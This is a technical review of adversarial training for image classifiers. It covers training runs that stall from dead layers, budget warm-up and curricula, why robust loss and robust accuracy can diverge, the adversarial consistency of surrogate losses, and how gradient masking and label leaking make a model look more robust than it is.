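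A few dead units do little harm, but if every unit in a layer is dead, the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning. The layers after it receive the same input for every image, so they can only produce a constant output. They can still learn how common each class is, which brings the loss to ln K if the classes are equally common and slightly lower if they are not. For MNIST, the loss is about 2.301 instead of ln 10 ≈ 2.303.

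Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training implicitly favours dead units because no perturbation can change their output. They found that whole layers usually die in narrow networks trained with large budgets. A narrow layer has fewer units, so fewer have to die before the signal is lost. Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, can keep the rest of the network trainable.

### Small networks

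Mądry and colleagues had already found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. They trained a series of MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They concluded that robust classification needs more capacity because the decision boundary has to be more complicated.

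Liu and colleagues later showed that lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Their two narrowest MNIST networks had the same layer widths as the second and third sizes in Mądry's series. Training failed to converge with a constant budget of 0.4, but the same networks reached competitive robust accuracy when they raised the budget gradually to 0.4. These networks could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training with the full budget from the start did not find one. This does not settle whether Mądry's smallest network had enough capacity.

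Larger networks can fail in the same way. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.45 and got 11.22% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The network gave every input the same scores, and roughly 11% of MNIST images show a 1, the most common digit. Plain adversarial training failed at budgets of 0.35 or more with every combination of optimiser, learning rate and random seed they tried. Shaeiri and colleagues also found that the robust training loss barely fell at budgets above about 0.35.

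That limit depends on the training setup. Liu and colleagues successfully trained their standard MNIST network with a constant budget of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.0001. In their main experiments, Shaeiri and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and trained for 30 epochs instead of 100. They reported that other learning rates made no major difference, so the rate alone may not explain the disagreement.

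### Warming up the budget

Budget warm-up starts training with a small or zero budget and raises it gradually to the target. Liu and colleagues tested a linear and a cosine schedule:

ε_lin(d) = (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D + ε_min

ε_cos(d) = ½ (1 − cos(πd/D)) · (ε_max − ε_min) + ε_min

Here d is the current epoch and D is the length of the schedule. Training clips the result to between zero and the target budget. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set ε_min to 0 and ε_max to 16/255, twice the target, so both schedules reach the target of 8/255 halfway through. The cosine schedule rises more slowly at first, and a quarter of the way through its budget is 2.3/255, compared with 4/255 for the linear one.

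The table gives their test errors, so lower is better. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients.

| Network and target budget | Schedule | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Constant | 1.56% | 8.58% | 15.18% | 19.58% |
| | Cosine | 1.08% | 6.64% | 14.36% | 16.78% |
| | Linear | 1.06% | 6.69% | 13.91% | 17.05% |
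| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Constant | 18.62% | 55.00% | 57.26% | 50.59% |
| | Cosine | 18.43% | 53.95% | 56.16% | 49.60% |
| | Linear | 18.55% | 53.46% | 55.69% | 49.66% |

Warm-up reduced the error in every column, but not all the reductions are reliable. On MNIST, it reduced the error under AutoPGD by about one point, which is less than the variation of about 1.5 points between runs. The reduction under Square Attack is more convincing, at 2.5 to 2.8 points with a spread of under 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the linear schedule reduced the error under PGD by 1.5 points, which is also well above the spread of about 0.2.

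Warming up the budget also made training on MNIST work over a wider range of learning rates. With a constant budget of 0.4 and the two higher learning rates that Liu and colleagues tried, some runs did well and others failed to converge. Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget did not work as well.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found almost no benefit from warming up the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10. They trained the same type of network with the same final budget, which they reached by a linear increase over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 53.6% without warm-up and between 53.3% and 53.7% with it.

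Pang and colleagues reported results for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues reported results for the final model after 200 epochs, by which time robust test accuracy has often fallen from its peak. Warm-up may have reduced that late decline in Liu's runs instead of helping the network learn more at the start, but neither group tested this.

### Curricula

Warm-up is a simple form of curriculum learning, which trains a model on easier examples before harder ones. In a two-stage version, Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, then used its weights as the starting point for five epochs at 0.4. The resulting network had 90% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Starting from an ordinary, non-robust network did not work.

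Plotting the robust loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones shows why the starting point mattered. When training started from random weights, the curve was convex at small perturbation budgets but not at large ones. When it started from the weights of a robust network, the curve was close to convex even at the larger budget, so gradient descent had an easier path.

Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch also worked on MNIST, with 91% accuracy at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, however, none of the gradual schedules that Shaeiri and colleagues tried gave good results at large budgets. The two-stage method did produce some robustness there, with 32% robust accuracy at 16/255 after starting from 8/255.

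Another kind of curriculum limits how wrong the network can be on an adversarial example. The P-SAT method of Sitawarin and colleagues measures difficulty as the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. PGD stops changing an image once this difference exceeds a threshold λ, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early adversarial examples therefore lie near the decision boundary, while the network can misclassify later ones with high confidence.

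On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, where plain adversarial training got stuck at 11.22%, P-SAT reached 97.9% clean accuracy and 58.5% under AutoAttack. The benefit was less clear on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255, where plain training already worked. P-SAT raised clean accuracy there from 41.7% to 52.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 15.2% to 12.2%.

Some methods use a warm-up phase before giving each image its own perturbation budget. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains with a budget of 4/255 until epoch 80. In one version, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.4% to 86.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.9% to 54.2%.

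In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019), "warm-up" instead means an initial phase in which every image has the same budget. On CIFAR-100, this phase raised a wide residual network's accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 13.7% to 24.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.8%.

### Vision transformers and pretrained models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, noticed that a small transformer made little progress in its first few epochs of adversarial training. Using 100 ImageNet classes, they tried raising the perturbation budget linearly to 4/255 over different numbers of epochs.

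| Warm-up epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | 30.5% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 34.9% |
| 30 | 56.1% | 34.5% |

On the full ImageNet, a ten-epoch warm-up raised a larger transformer's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. Lighter data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as blending two of them) then added 9.4 points, and increasing weight decay added another 3.0.

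A ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, also failed to learn despite warm-up when trained with heavy augmentation. Its accuracy was 0.08%, about chance for 1,000 classes. With warm-up, light augmentation and stronger weight decay, the same architecture reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run can therefore stay at chance for reasons other than the budget.

The largest effects come from fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained network to a new task. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially trained networks that had learned general image features without any attack. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. With a constant attack budget of 4/255, it took about 10 of the 50 epochs to start rising on Caltech256 (everyday objects), 25 on Stanford Cars and more than 30 on FGVC-Aircraft.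 Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

Their solution is a schedule with two bends. The budget is zero until epoch T₁, rises linearly until epoch T₂ and then stays at the target:

ε(t) = ε_target · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁), for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the results at 4/255 included the following.

| Network and task | Clean, constant | Clean, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
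|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer, Aircraft | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Swin transformer, Caltech256 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.2% | 70.0% | 2.9% | 19.3% |

The schedule changed robust accuracy a lot when training with a constant budget had almost failed, but little when it had worked. This fits the mixed results for training from scratch. The gradual rise also matters. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from zero to the full budget, validation accuracy fell back to its initial level and recovered only if the switch came early. For networks that were already robust before fine-tuning, the schedule usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

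Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the delay causes the poor results by leaving fewer epochs for learning. The correlation between the two is above 90%, but a difficult task could cause both, and they leave open whether other factors contribute. Training the delayed runs for longer would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling a slow run from a stuck one

A long plateau alone does not mean that a run is stuck. On the Aircraft task, the loss stayed flat for at least 25 epochs before the network began to learn. Several checks based on the mechanisms above are more informative, and all of them use a large, varied set of training images.

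| Check | Slow run | Run with a dead layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm in each layer | Small but not zero | Zero in the dead layer and all earlier ones |
| Units that output zero for every image | Some, but not a whole layer | Every unit in at least one layer |
| Class scores | Vary slightly between images | Identical for every image |
| Predicted classes | Often several, sometimes one | One |
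| Clean and robust loss | Close | Identical |

The gradient norm for the whole network can hide a dead layer. The layers after it still receive a gradient because the mix of classes varies from batch to batch, so the total norm does not fall to zero. It is safer to check each layer's gradient separately and exclude weight decay, which keeps changing the weights even when the loss has no gradient. The dead-layer column assumes that no skip connection carries the signal around the layer.

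A network near its initial weights may predict one class for every image only because that class has a slightly higher score. If the scores still vary between images, the network is responding to its input and may yet learn. Accuracy can help identify a run that always predicts one class, because it equals that class's share of the data.

Some runs fit neither column. A network with very small weights can give almost identical scores without having a dead layer, and its gradients may be too small for it to learn much. One test is to continue training briefly from the same weights with a budget of zero. If the loss starts to fall, the network can still learn and the budget was probably the obstacle. If it doesn't, training a fresh copy without an attack shows whether the problem lies in the data, the learning rate or the architecture.

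### Reading the loss during warm-up

Warm-up removes the plateau from the training curve partly by changing what the curve measures. When the budget is zero, the logged robust loss is the clean loss. As the budget rises, the loss can increase even if the network stays the same or improves.

The worst-case loss for logistic regression is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). For a fixed classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 50 and an example with y w·x = 2, this is ln(1 + exp(−2 + 50ε)).

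| Budget ε | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 0.02 | 0.313 |
| 0.04 | 0.693 |

The loss increases more than fivefold even though the weights don't change. A flat loss during warm-up could therefore mean that the network is gaining robustness about as fast as the attack is getting stronger.

A falling loss early in warm-up can also mislead, because it may reflect only better clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues measured clean loss and robust loss at 4/255 on validation images while fine-tuning a Swin transformer on Cars. While the training budget was zero, the clean loss fell but the robust loss rose. The robust loss fell only after the budget began to increase.

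With two classes, P-SAT's threshold caps the training loss at about −ln((1 − λ)/2), which is 0.69 when λ = 0 and 3.0 when λ = 0.9. A low loss early in the curriculum is therefore partly due to the cap.

Comparing the loss across epochs requires a fixed attack. The simplest way to keep the attack fixed is to measure the loss after every epoch on the same held-out images, with the target budget and the same number of attack steps. The training loss becomes easier to compare once the budget reaches its target, if the other attack settings also stay constant.

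## Why the loss and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions

Even when the attack never changes, the robust loss can be misleading, because cross-entropy depends on how much probability the classifier gives the correct class, while accuracy depends only on whether its prediction is correct. Accuracy can therefore improve while the loss rises, or worsen while the loss falls.

### Confidence and correctness

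Suppose three classifiers face the same attack on a two-class task. A prediction is right if the correct class gets a probability above 0.5. The table gives that probability on the attacked images.

| Model | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Robust accuracy | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of images, at 0.6 | 40% of images, at 0.4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| B | 70% of images, at 0.9 | 30% of images, at 0.01 | 70% | 1.46 |
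| C | 50% of images, at 0.9 | 50% of images, at 0.45 | 50% | 0.45 |

Model A's loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 on each right prediction and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.67. Model B makes fewer mistakes, but each has a loss of 4.6, and together they account for 95% of its loss. Model C makes more mistakes than A, but they are all narrow, with a loss of 0.80 each, and its loss on each right prediction is just 0.11.

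If A and B were two checkpoints from the same run, the loss would more than double from A to B while accuracy rose by ten points. B's loss is even above ln 2 (0.693), the loss from giving each of two classes a probability of one half. Robust test loss can therefore rise late in training without an equally large fall in accuracy.

Confidence can also change without affecting any prediction. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Halving every score leaves the classes in the same order but brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes, halving the scores replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.01 becomes 0.09. For model B, halving the scores would cut the loss from 1.46 to 0.92 and leave accuracy at 70%.

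The loss does set one limit on the error. A wrong prediction gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, however many classes there are, so it costs at least ln 2. For the same images and the same attack,

robust error ≤ robust loss / ln 2

A loss of 0.1 guarantees a robust error of at most 14%, but a loss of 0.45 guarantees only that the error is at most 65%, and a loss above 0.693 guarantees nothing. A high loss can also occur with a low error rate, because a few mistakes can raise the average loss to any level if the classifier is confident enough in them.

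### How far the two rankings can diverge

The more classes there are, the more the losses of correct and incorrect predictions overlap. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, showed that with K classes, the loss can be almost ln K for a correct prediction and as low as ln 2 for an incorrect one. With ten classes, a classifier that assigns probability 0.12 to the correct class and slightly less than 0.10 to each of the others is correct, with a loss of 2.12. One that assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a single wrong class is incorrect, but its loss is only 0.71.

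Le and colleagues then compared worst-case loss with worst-case error, so the strength of the attack could not affect the comparison. They proved that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if it has one value for correct predictions and a higher one for wrong predictions, apart from a constant that may depend on the label. Such a loss is flat everywhere except at the jump between the two values, so gradient descent cannot use it.

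They also proved that the disagreement can be almost total. For any positive budget, some dataset and pair of classifiers exist for which a robust error near 100% goes with a lower worst-case cross-entropy than a robust error of zero. A ten-class version of their construction works as follows:

1. All the images have the same label, and the attacker can move 99% of them to one particular point.
2. One classifier is right and almost certain everywhere except at that point, where it gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Its worst-case loss is about 0.71 and its robust accuracy is 1%.
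3. Another classifier gives the correct class 0.12 everywhere and splits the rest equally. Its worst-case loss is 2.12 and its robust accuracy is 100%.

No trained network would look like either of these, but milder reversals occur. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues compared a robust ResNet-18 with eight other published networks. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and a higher loss than the ResNet-18, and this held for all three ways of limiting the attacker they tried. For every pair, they also found a test image that one network misclassified with a lower loss than the other had when classifying it correctly. They picked those images to show the reversal, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often training curves are misleading.

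### Attacks that raise the loss without causing an error

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, so the gap between loss and accuracy also affects the attack. With two classes, a perfect maximiser would still find an error whenever one exists within the budget, because raising the loss lowers the correct class's probability, and the classifier predicts the other class once that probability falls below 0.5. With three or more classes, the correct class's probability can fall well below 0.5 and still be the highest, because the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

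Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues (2023) worked through a small example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. A linear classifier gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is 1, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Perturbation | Scores | Probabilities | Loss | Prediction |
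|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.55 | Right |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.97 | Right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest loss within the budget, but it raises the probability of both wrong classes equally, and neither overtakes class 1. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) leaves class 1 with slightly more probability but moves most of the rest to class 3, which overtakes class 1. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would find the first perturbation, and the input would be counted as robust when it is not.

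Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the same pattern in a VGG-16 network they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. On average, PGD raised the loss more when it fooled the network than when it failed, but the increases overlapped between the two groups. In the ten failed attacks with the largest increases, the network spread its probability over many classes and no wrong class dominated, as expected from the three-class example. These results do not prove that another perturbation would have fooled the network on those ten images.

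Xia and colleagues distinguish this problem from a weak search, in which the attack fails to find the input with the highest loss. More steps and restarts can improve a weak search, but they cannot help when the classifier gets the highest-loss input right and a different allowed input wrong. In that case, changing the attack's loss function can help.

The table shows Le and colleagues' accuracy measurements for three robust ResNet-18 networks, which give an idea of the size of the effect. The first two columns of results use AutoPGD, one maximising cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The DLR is based on the gap between the best wrong class's score and the correct class's score. The minimum-margin attack also works on this gap.

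| Dataset and budget | Cross-entropy | DLR | Minimum margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.4% | 57.6% | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 33.6% | 28.9% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 29.4% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% |

On CIFAR-100, changing only the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the measured accuracy by almost five points. But the attack found more errors with cross-entropy on two larger networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet. AutoAttack includes both versions.

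### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues argue against the min-max objective because it makes training a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error. The trainer can sensibly minimise this bound, since the error can never exceed it, but it makes no sense for the attacker to maximise it, since the bound can be high even when the error is zero.

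They therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the negative margin is

Mⱼ(x + δ) = score of class j − score of the correct class

If the highest value over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. If it is negative, no perturbation within the budget can cause one. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), follows from this:

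1. For each wrong class, search for the perturbation that maximises that class's negative margin.
2. Keep the perturbation with the highest value across all the classes.
3. In training, update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA measured robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast. But an existing targeted version of AutoPGD matched or slightly outperformed it on all nine.

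The results for training were less clear. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested both the last checkpoint and the one that performed best on held-out images.

| Training attack | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | AutoPGD, best | AutoPGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

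With ten steps, the two methods were about equally robust at their best checkpoints. BETA's robustness hardly declined afterwards, whereas that of the network trained with PGD fell by over six points under PGD-40. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the same network fell by less than two points under AutoPGD, which is normally the stronger attack.

Robey and colleagues concluded that the late decline in robust accuracy, known as robust overfitting, comes from using the wrong objective for the attacker. Their experiment shows that BETA reduced the decline, but not why, because BETA changes more than the objective. It also runs a separate search for every wrong class, so the network trains on different perturbations found with far more computation. A two-class task would be a useful test because cross-entropy and the negative margin have the same maximiser there, so any decline that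 remained could not come from the difference between the two objectives.

BETA's extra searches take a lot of compute. It needs nine per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Its guarantee also depends on each search finding the true maximum, so BETA, like PGD, can still miss errors in a deep network.

### Which losses are safe to minimise

Even with a perfect attack, training that minimizes the worst-case loss may not minimize robust error. A loss is adversarially consistent if minimizing its worst-case value also minimizes robust error for every data distribution. Most of the theory covers two classes with labels +1 and −1, where the classifier computes one score and the loss φ(α) depends on α, the label times the score. The prediction is right when α is positive. Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)).

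Without an attacker, consistency is easy to achieve. Any convex loss has it if it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there, which covers the logistic loss. With an attacker, the condition is much stricter. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

inf over α of ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

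For a point equally likely to belong to either class, the left side is the lowest achievable expected loss and the right side is the loss at a score of zero. The condition therefore requires that some nonzero score have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss satisfies it, because the average of a convex function's values at α and −α is never below its value at zero.

| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest average | Adversarially consistent |
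|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| ρ-margin | 1 − α/ρ, clipped to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1/(1 + e^(α − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |

Frank and Niles-Weed give an example of how convex losses fail. Both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the attacker's budget is large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. Always predicting the same class gives the best possible robust error, 50%. A classifier that scores 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move any input to a point where the prediction is wrong. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, but every prediction under attack is still wrong.

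This distribution is unusual, and convex losses are consistent on many others. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that for data with a probability density, a loss such as the logistic is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. For example, if the two classes follow one-dimensional normal distributions with equal variances and means of 0 and 4, the logistic loss is consistent for budgets below 2, half the distance between the means. If the means are equal and the variances differ, it is consistent at every budget.

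Convex losses that are consistent without an attacker remain consistent with one whenever the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, because some classifier then has zero robust error. With a budget of ε = 8/255, this requires any two images from different classes to differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel channel, as photographs of different objects normally do. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain poor robustness on ordinary image datasets, although Frank leaves open when the best robust classifier is unique in general.

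Consistency describes what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, but real training usually stops well short of it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds how far the robust error can be above its minimum (the excess error) when the loss is a given distance above its own (the excess loss). For adversarially consistent losses, the bound on the excess error is proportional to the excess loss. For convex losses, the bound depends on the data distribution. Even without an attacker, smooth and strictly convex losses can in general guarantee only a bound proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 may leave an excess error of around 0.1.

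*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) extends such bounds to more than two classes and to restricted families of models, which is closer to the case of a network with a fixed architecture. It also introduces smooth losses for adversarial training that have these guarantees.

With the consistent losses, training can fail to correct mistakes. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every wrong prediction, so its gradient there is zero and those images contribute nothing to training. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat for confident mistakes. Cross-entropy keeps a strong gradient in both cases, which helps explain why researchers still train with it. Switching to a consistent loss wouldn't make the curves reliable either, because the ρ-margin loss still varies among correct predictions and, when comparing two imperfect classifiers, can be lower for the one with lower robust accuracy.

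### Similar losses and different accuracies

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports what looks like an extreme mismatch between loss and accuracy. Durgule adversarially trained two small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Training used 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for the other, on pixel values from 0 to 1. At the end of a PGD-20 attack, their mean losses were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were almost 60 points apart.

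Durgule recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, while the 60-point difference in accuracy is at a budget of 0.2.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At a budget of 0.1, the two robust networks had similar losses, and their accuracies differed by only 2.3 points. The comparison is therefore not evidence that loss and accuracy diverge widely under the same attack. It does show that a loss measured at one budget can be almost useless for predicting accuracy at a larger one.

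The measurements also differ in their test images and random starts. The losses use one random start on 3,000 test images per network, all of which the network classified correctly before the attack. The accuracies use the worst of three starts on all 10,000 test images. Durgule found that the number of attack steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly than the mean loss did. That number depends directly on errors, so it avoids the problem of confidence.

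### Label smoothing and regularised objectives

The loss in a training log may not be plain cross-entropy. Label smoothing, for instance, trains the network towards a less certain target. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Xia and colleagues mention a variant of adversarial training that applies smoothed labels to adversarial examples.

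Smoothing raises the lowest possible loss, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the target.

| Prediction, with ten classes | Plain loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class at 0.999, the rest shared equally | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Correct class at 0.91, the rest shared equally | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Every class at 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A smoothed loss of 0.50 is therefore a perfect fit, and the loss rises if the network becomes more confident in correct answers beyond that point. Uniform guessing still gives a loss of ln 10, so that value remains a usable reference for a flat start. The smallest possible loss on a misclassified example is now 1.08 instead of 0.69, so the earlier limit on robust error needs a different divisor.

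When an objective has several terms, the total can also fall while the robustness term gets worse. Durgule's training loss gave equal weight to clean and adversarial images. If the clean loss falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the adversarial loss rises from 1.20 to 1.30, the logged loss, which is their average, falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

The same can happen with TRADES. With 1/λ = 5, an accuracy term of 0.60 and a smoothness term of 0.10 give a total of 1.10. If the terms later become 0.30 and 0.14, the total falls to 1.00, although the attack now changes the network's predictions more. Raising 1/λ to 6 would increase the first total to 1.20 without any change in the network. Some training code also adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the logged value. Comparisons between runs are safer if each term is logged separately and plain cross-entropy and accuracy are measured on the same attacked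 images.

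## When the training attack weakens and robustness is overstated

An attack can match the worst-case loss but never exceed it. For any fixed weights and images, therefore,

logged robust loss = worst-case loss − shortfall

where the shortfall is the amount by which the attack misses the worst perturbation. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. They point out that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the true average, whereas a robust loss is biased downwards. Using more images does not remove this bias.

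Suppose a log shows a robust loss of 1.50 at epoch 50 and 1.20 at epoch 60.

| | Worst-case loss | Shortfall | Logged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Epoch 60, if the classifier improved | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Epoch 60, if the attack weakened | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The training curve is the same in both cases, but a stronger attack on the same images can help tell them apart. If the stronger attack reaches a loss of 2.00 at epoch 60, the training attack's loss of 1.20 is at least 0.80 below the worst case. If the stronger attack also stops at 1.20, the training attack may be close to the worst case, or both attacks may be failing for the same reason.

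### Gradient masking

An attack can weaken during training even if its settings never change, because it follows gradients that depend on the model's weights. Gradient masking occurs when those gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples, so a fragile model looks robust.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training with a single-step attack has two kinds of solution. In one, the loss is low everywhere within the budget. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss is low at the point the attack produces but high elsewhere. The training loss is close to zero in both, so minimizing it does not favor the robust solution.

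A one-pixel example shows how the degenerate solution can arise. The attacker can shift the pixel by δ, measured in units of the budget, and the loss is as follows.

| Shift δ | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

1. Early in training, the loss rises steadily towards δ = −1. FGSM follows the slope at the clean image and finds the worst case.
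2. A weight update meant to lower the loss at δ = −1 also bends the loss near the clean image and creates a small bump, which reverses the slope at δ = 0.
3. FGSM now moves the pixel to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.1. The logged loss falls sharply.
4. Training no longer produces examples near δ = −1, so it has little reason to lower the loss of 3.0 there.

PGD with small steps also fails if it starts from the clean image, because it climbs the bump and stays at δ = 0.1. It reaches the worst case if it starts anywhere left of −0.1. A uniformly random start has a 45% chance of landing there, so five independent starts all fail about 5% of the time.

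Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of distortion in an ImageNet network trained with a single-step attack that moves each image towards its least likely class. On 1,000 test images, this attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached against an ordinary network, but only 7% against the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so a flat loss does not explain the result.

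The single-step attack caused a 26.6% error rate when it used the adversarially trained network's own gradients, but adversarial examples made on an undefended network caused 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the network's own gradients were misleading.

Gradients can also vanish because a network is too confident. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and the computer eventually rounds it to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network on which PGD failed for this reason. Dividing all its class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction,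 made the attack much more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients from the same cause in networks that classify marks on ballot papers.

### Label leaking

In single-step training, one warning sign is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network with FGSM. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

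They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and recover the label. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made without it. The effect disappeared when they used a multi-step attack or one that did not use the true label.

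However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same pattern with an attack that never used the true label. The attack's step lowered these networks' loss instead of raising it, which fits the gradient masking explanation, in which the attack moves the image in a harmless or even helpful direction.

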